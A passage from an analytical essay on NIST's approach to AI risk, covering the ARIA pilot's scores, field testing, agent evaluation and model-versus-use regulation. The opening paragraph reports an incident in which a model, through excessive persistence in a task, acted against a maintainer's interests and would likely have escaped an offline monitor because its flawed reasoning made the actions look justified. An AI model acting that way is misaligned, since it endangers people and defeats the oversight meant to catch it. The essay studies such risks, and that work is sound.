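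A model's bad tendencies can also weaken the safeguards around it. Anthropic had a similar incident of its own with Mythos 5, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that the company's offline monitor would probably not have flagged it, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified.

Within four years, Sherman's worry had come true in one respect, since a model was acting against people's interests in ways its makers did not intend. Excessive persistence in an assigned task seems to have been enough, without self-awareness or a survival instinct. The danger to the maintainer was immediate, so it is hard to treat model-level risk as a problem for the distant future. However, the incident doesn't show that such risks deserve more money than biased hiring or policing. The experiments cover only cybersecurity challenges, and nobody has compared their results with the number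 of people ordinary systems harm.

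## Whether risk in context can be measured and managed

Tabassi has said that people cannot improve what they cannot measure, and that no single number can capture a quality such as fairness. Tabassi and colleagues went further in the 2026 workshop paper on AI agents, which opens with "We cannot govern what we cannot measure." If that is right, and nobody can measure the social part of a system's risk, then nobody can manage the problem that the sociotechnical view describes.

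Tabassi admits the work is hard. In Nextgov's *Creating Responsible AI Presents 'Major Technical Challenges,' NIST Official Says* (2023), she wanted testers to identify a system's impact on a community so that they could also measure how large that impact was.

One possible reply is to combine several kinds of evidence, as speakers recommended at a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind wanted evaluators to check their findings with many different types of assessment. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research called this "convergent validity". If a fault appears in benchmark results and is also reported by a group of users and a panel of experts, it is less likely to be an artefact of one method.

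This works only if the tests measure the same thing, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) complains that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. Combining tests also cannot measure a risk that nobody tries to test. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools by race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said at the National Academies workshop that advocates who asked about disability were told it would be too hard to measure.

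### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried the combined approach in a research programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) set out a draft design in June 2024, before Tabassi left the agency. Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025).

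The applications were chatbots, and NIST gave them three harmless tasks that stood in for more serious risks. TV Spoilers, in which a chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, stood in for the risk of revealing private or dangerous information. Meal Planner, in which it had to respect a user's diet, stood in for the risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias. Pathfinder, a travel task, stood in for the risk of confidently stated falsehoods.

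Testing had three levels. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed script. The Meal Planner script had eight prompts about Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, with complications such as a nut allergy, a $50 budget and a guest with coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot release forbidden content or withhold content it should have given. One suggested attack was to get it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used the chatbot roughly as they would in everyday life, for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire.

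Annotators read the resulting conversations and labelled the problems. NIST (2025) reports that the whole pilot had seven annotators and 508 annotated dialogues. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for three of the applications, based on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions.

They converted every answer to a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk, and combined the scores in stages. In the meal planner's model test, the annotators' five items scored 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, for an average of 6.30. In its field test, the annotators' score of 3.56 and the users' score of 2.03 averaged 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the three test scores.

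| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV summaries | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application did worst on a different kind of test. This is the pilot's best evidence for combining the tests, because someone who had run only the scripts would have judged the travel and TV applications more favorably. But the pattern could also be due to chance. The samples were small and the scores were reported without estimates of uncertainty, which is why Greenberg and colleagues decline to rank the models.

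The meal planner is a good test case for what to do when methods disagree. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults that annotators caught, that the model may handle scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. The field test understates the risk if users missed the faults, while the model test overstates it if the script was unrealistic. The pilot doesn't establish which explanation is right, so the meal planner's developer would know that something was wrong but not which result to believe.

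The overall score also depends on the choice to take the highest of the three test scores. Averaging them would give the meal planner 4.16 instead of 6.30. Taking the highest is cautious and fairly sensible for safety, but the highest of three noisy scores will tend to be too high. Greenberg and colleagues publish the whole tree of scores, so a reader who dislikes the rule can apply another.

I consider this a partial success for Tabassi's position. The pilot shows that evaluators can collect and combine different kinds of evidence while keeping each kind visible. But it scored only validity and reliability, one of the AI RMF's seven trustworthiness characteristics, and left out fairness and privacy, which are probably harder to measure. Even for validity and reliability, in 111 of 964 risk judgments, annotators could not determine whether a chatbot had broken its rules.

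### The case for testing in real use

Reva Schwartz, the lead author of NIST's bias report, has since left the agency and argued for much more testing of this kind. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's first-order effects, meaning its immediate outputs, from second-order effects, meaning what follows when people use them. A benchmark can measure how often a chatbot answers correctly, but not whether office staff check the answers or slowly lose the skill to do so.

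Their procedure starts with people who have a stake in the system helping to define the problem and the goals. Red teamers then look for ways the system fails, and field testing shows to what extent those failures occur in regular use. By this standard, the ARIA pilot measured mostly first-order effects. Its questionnaire included a question about how likely field testers were to cook the recommended meal, but the answers are only stated intentions, and the published scores do not use them.

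*Reality Check* is a position paper, so it argues for field testing but doesn't test whether field tests predict harm better than benchmarks do. Its reasons are good, but the method has drawbacks. People use AI in so many ways that a small field test may miss the important ones, and a second group of users may behave differently from the first. Long-term effects also take so long to observe that the developer may have replaced the model by then.

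Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose to address the problem of scale through the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. FRAME plans to have large remote panels of people carry out tasks with commercial AI systems and describe how they use, adapt or abandon them. A "metrics hub" will turn these accounts into indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience. Waters calls the variation between users "user entropy", and FRAME aims to measure it rather than remove it as noise.

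Sponsors would pay for shared trials, which should cost each organisation less than building its own. But the trials may not be independent if a sponsor also sells the system being tested. FRAME will use substitute tasks for high-stakes risks to protect participants from harm. This is a sensible precaution after the July 2026 incident, in which a realistic test endangered a bystander, but evaluators will have to show that results on the substitute also hold for the real task. FRAME is still developing its infrastructure, so it is too early to know whether its indicators will lead to better decisions.

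Schwartz was first author of the ARIA plan, *Reality Check* and the FRAME paper, and Waters worked on all three, so agreement among the three documents shouldn't count as three separate endorsements.

### Why benchmarks fail for AI agents

Tabassi and colleagues make a similar case about agents. Their April 2026 paper summarises a workshop of more than 40 experts that Brookings hosted the previous October with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. Because the paper reports a workshop rather than an experiment, it is decent evidence of what specialists thought was missing but much weaker evidence that their remedies would work.

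They first object that a benchmark's single accuracy score hides how much an agent varies from run to run. Suppose two agents each score 80% on 100 tasks. One always completes the same 80 tasks, while the other completes any given task eight times out of ten. A company could limit the first agent to the tasks it does well, but it couldn't do that with the second.

An agent also changes its surroundings and responds to what people do next, so its performance depends heavily on the setting. Tabassi and colleagues therefore want controlled pilots and trials with real users, for whom they consider current simulations a poor substitute, followed by monitoring after release. Some of the other problems they raise apply to language models generally. Test questions leak into training data, developers optimise for the test, and a better score may only reflect more spending on computation.

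The workshop compared agents to the Wright brothers' aircraft, impressive in a demonstration but not reliable enough for regular service. Agents have improved a lot since October 2025, so the comparison may be out of date. The point about variation still holds, because a higher average doesn't show how much performance varies.

Tabassi and colleagues sort the research they want into three layers:

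1. The technical foundations of agents, including memory, security, very long tasks and groups of agents that interact.
2. Their effects in actual deployments, such as whether people can keep control of an agent that acts faster than they can review.
3. Oversight by governments and public interest bodies, including who is liable, what agents should log and who pays for independent evaluation.

Tabassi and colleagues conclude that evaluating agents is "a fundamentally sociotechnical challenge". This follows more clearly for the second and third layers than for the first. Laboratory tests can reveal much about whether an attacker can take over an agent's tools, but they can't show how an office would respond. Tabassi and colleagues also acknowledge that field tests are expensive, which limits who can run them, and they doubt that grants alone can support the outside evaluators they want.

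### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The voluntary AI RMF leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, and NIST's newer work on evaluation gives them more freedom still. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, offers a four-stage method for designing customised tests. In September NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. Future versions of ARIA will let agencies and industries fit the scores to their own risk tolerance, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. With these changes, a company could end up designing the test, running it and choosing the pass mark.

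An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects to this arrangement on grounds of expertise and legitimacy. It argues that firms lack independence and that their routines can filter out the information about risk that a regulator wants. Subjective assessment methods leave many opportunities for such filtering. According to *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, organisations rely heavily on subjective scores for likelihood and impact, and more subjectivity enters when technical teams explain the results to executives.

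The usual reply is that regulators lack the staff or knowledge to do this themselves. The Knight essay accepts that developers and deployers have essential expertise, but it argues that policymakers should give them incentives to involve outsiders in deciding where and how to reduce risk. Tabassi's hybrid approach to regulation allows for this, but it answers the objection only for uses where someone passes the extra rules. ARIA will not fill the gap because NIST does not intend it as a certification programme.

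### Risk management as ritual

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with earlier technological disasters and warns against "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as audits and documentation that people complete without considering how doing so makes anything safer. An organisation could easily treat the AI RMF this way, by writing something under every subcategory and then deploying the system unchanged.

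In one of their examples, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX-8. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. The evidence from the tanker may have been good, but it came from a different context of use.

Kroll and colleagues describe a model whose developers were explicitly worried about bias and still missed it. The model allocated extra care to high-risk patients and used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. An exercise like the AI RMF's Map function might have caught the problem, but only if someone had questioned using costs to measure need.

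Kroll and colleagues share Tabassi's main premise. They consider model tests necessary but insufficient, and want organisations to appoint senior safety staff, reward persistent critics and examine near misses. The AI RMF's Govern function leaves room for all of this, but a voluntary document can't supply the incentives. A rough way to tell whether assessments have become a ritual is to check whether they ever change a decision. If a company has completed 50 assessments and never delayed, altered or cancelled a product, either its products are unusually safe or the assessments have little effect.

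### Governing models or governing uses

A regulator could plausibly inspect every leading AI model but not every use of one, which is a serious practical objection to putting context first. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, supporters of rules for models also argue that some outputs are harmful in themselves.

Critics reply that such rules block useful applications and prevent little harm. At the National Academies workshop, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University gave the example of phishing emails, which are hard to address without considering how users behave. An honest email asking an employee to open an invoice can use the same words as a fraudulent one.

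The Knight essay finds many of the critics' arguments convincing. It cites Hurricane Katrina, after which the recovery effort put $14.5 billion into flood control. Nearly 1,400 people had died, partly because the levees failed but also because public services had been weakened and other infrastructure failed. The comparison is useful up to a point, since the levees still needed repair even though repairing them alone would be a mistake.

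I don't think regulators should choose between rules on models and rules on uses. Regulating so many uses is less daunting than it sounds, because hospitals, banks and airlines already have their own regulators. Those regulators can judge how a tool affects patients or borrowers, but a hospital has no good way to test whether a model would help someone write malware. The essay's recommendations suggest a similar division, since they would make deployers responsible for the risks of their use cases but not for systemic risks. Rules on models seem most useful where a dangerous capability is hard to contain after release, and rules on uses where the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another.

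### Does the framework reduce harm?

Counting the organisations that use the AI RMF would show how widely it is used, but not whether it reduces harm. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a January report for NIST, Lane (2026) considered how to measure the effects of AI standards. Lane found very little work on whether standards in general achieve their goals, and called the literature on emerging technologies such as AI "even more scarce or nonexistent". The report covers documents from formal standards bodies, not the AI RMF, so it doesn't establish that nobody has studied the framework, but anyone studying the framework's effects would face much the same difficulties.

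Lane proposes setting out how a standard should produce its benefits and then estimating what would have happened without it. Suppose firms that adopt a standard go from 20 harmful incidents a year to 12, while similar firms that don't adopt it go from 20 to 15. The drop of five at the second group suggests that the standard prevented only three of the eight incidents that disappeared at the first. Someone who compared only the adopters' figures before and after would conclude that it prevented all eight.

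Even three could be too many. Firms that volunteer may already be more careful than the rest, and they may follow several standards at once. A firm that starts looking harder for incidents may record more of them and so appear to get worse. Lane warns that randomised trials can be extremely expensive, though studies using existing data can be quite cheap. Lane has not yet applied the method to AI standards.

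ARIA doesn't answer the question either, because it tests applications, not the organisations that manage them. A better test might come from a hospital group that introduced the AI RMF at different sites in different years. If the group had recorded incidents the same way throughout, it could compare the early sites with the late ones.
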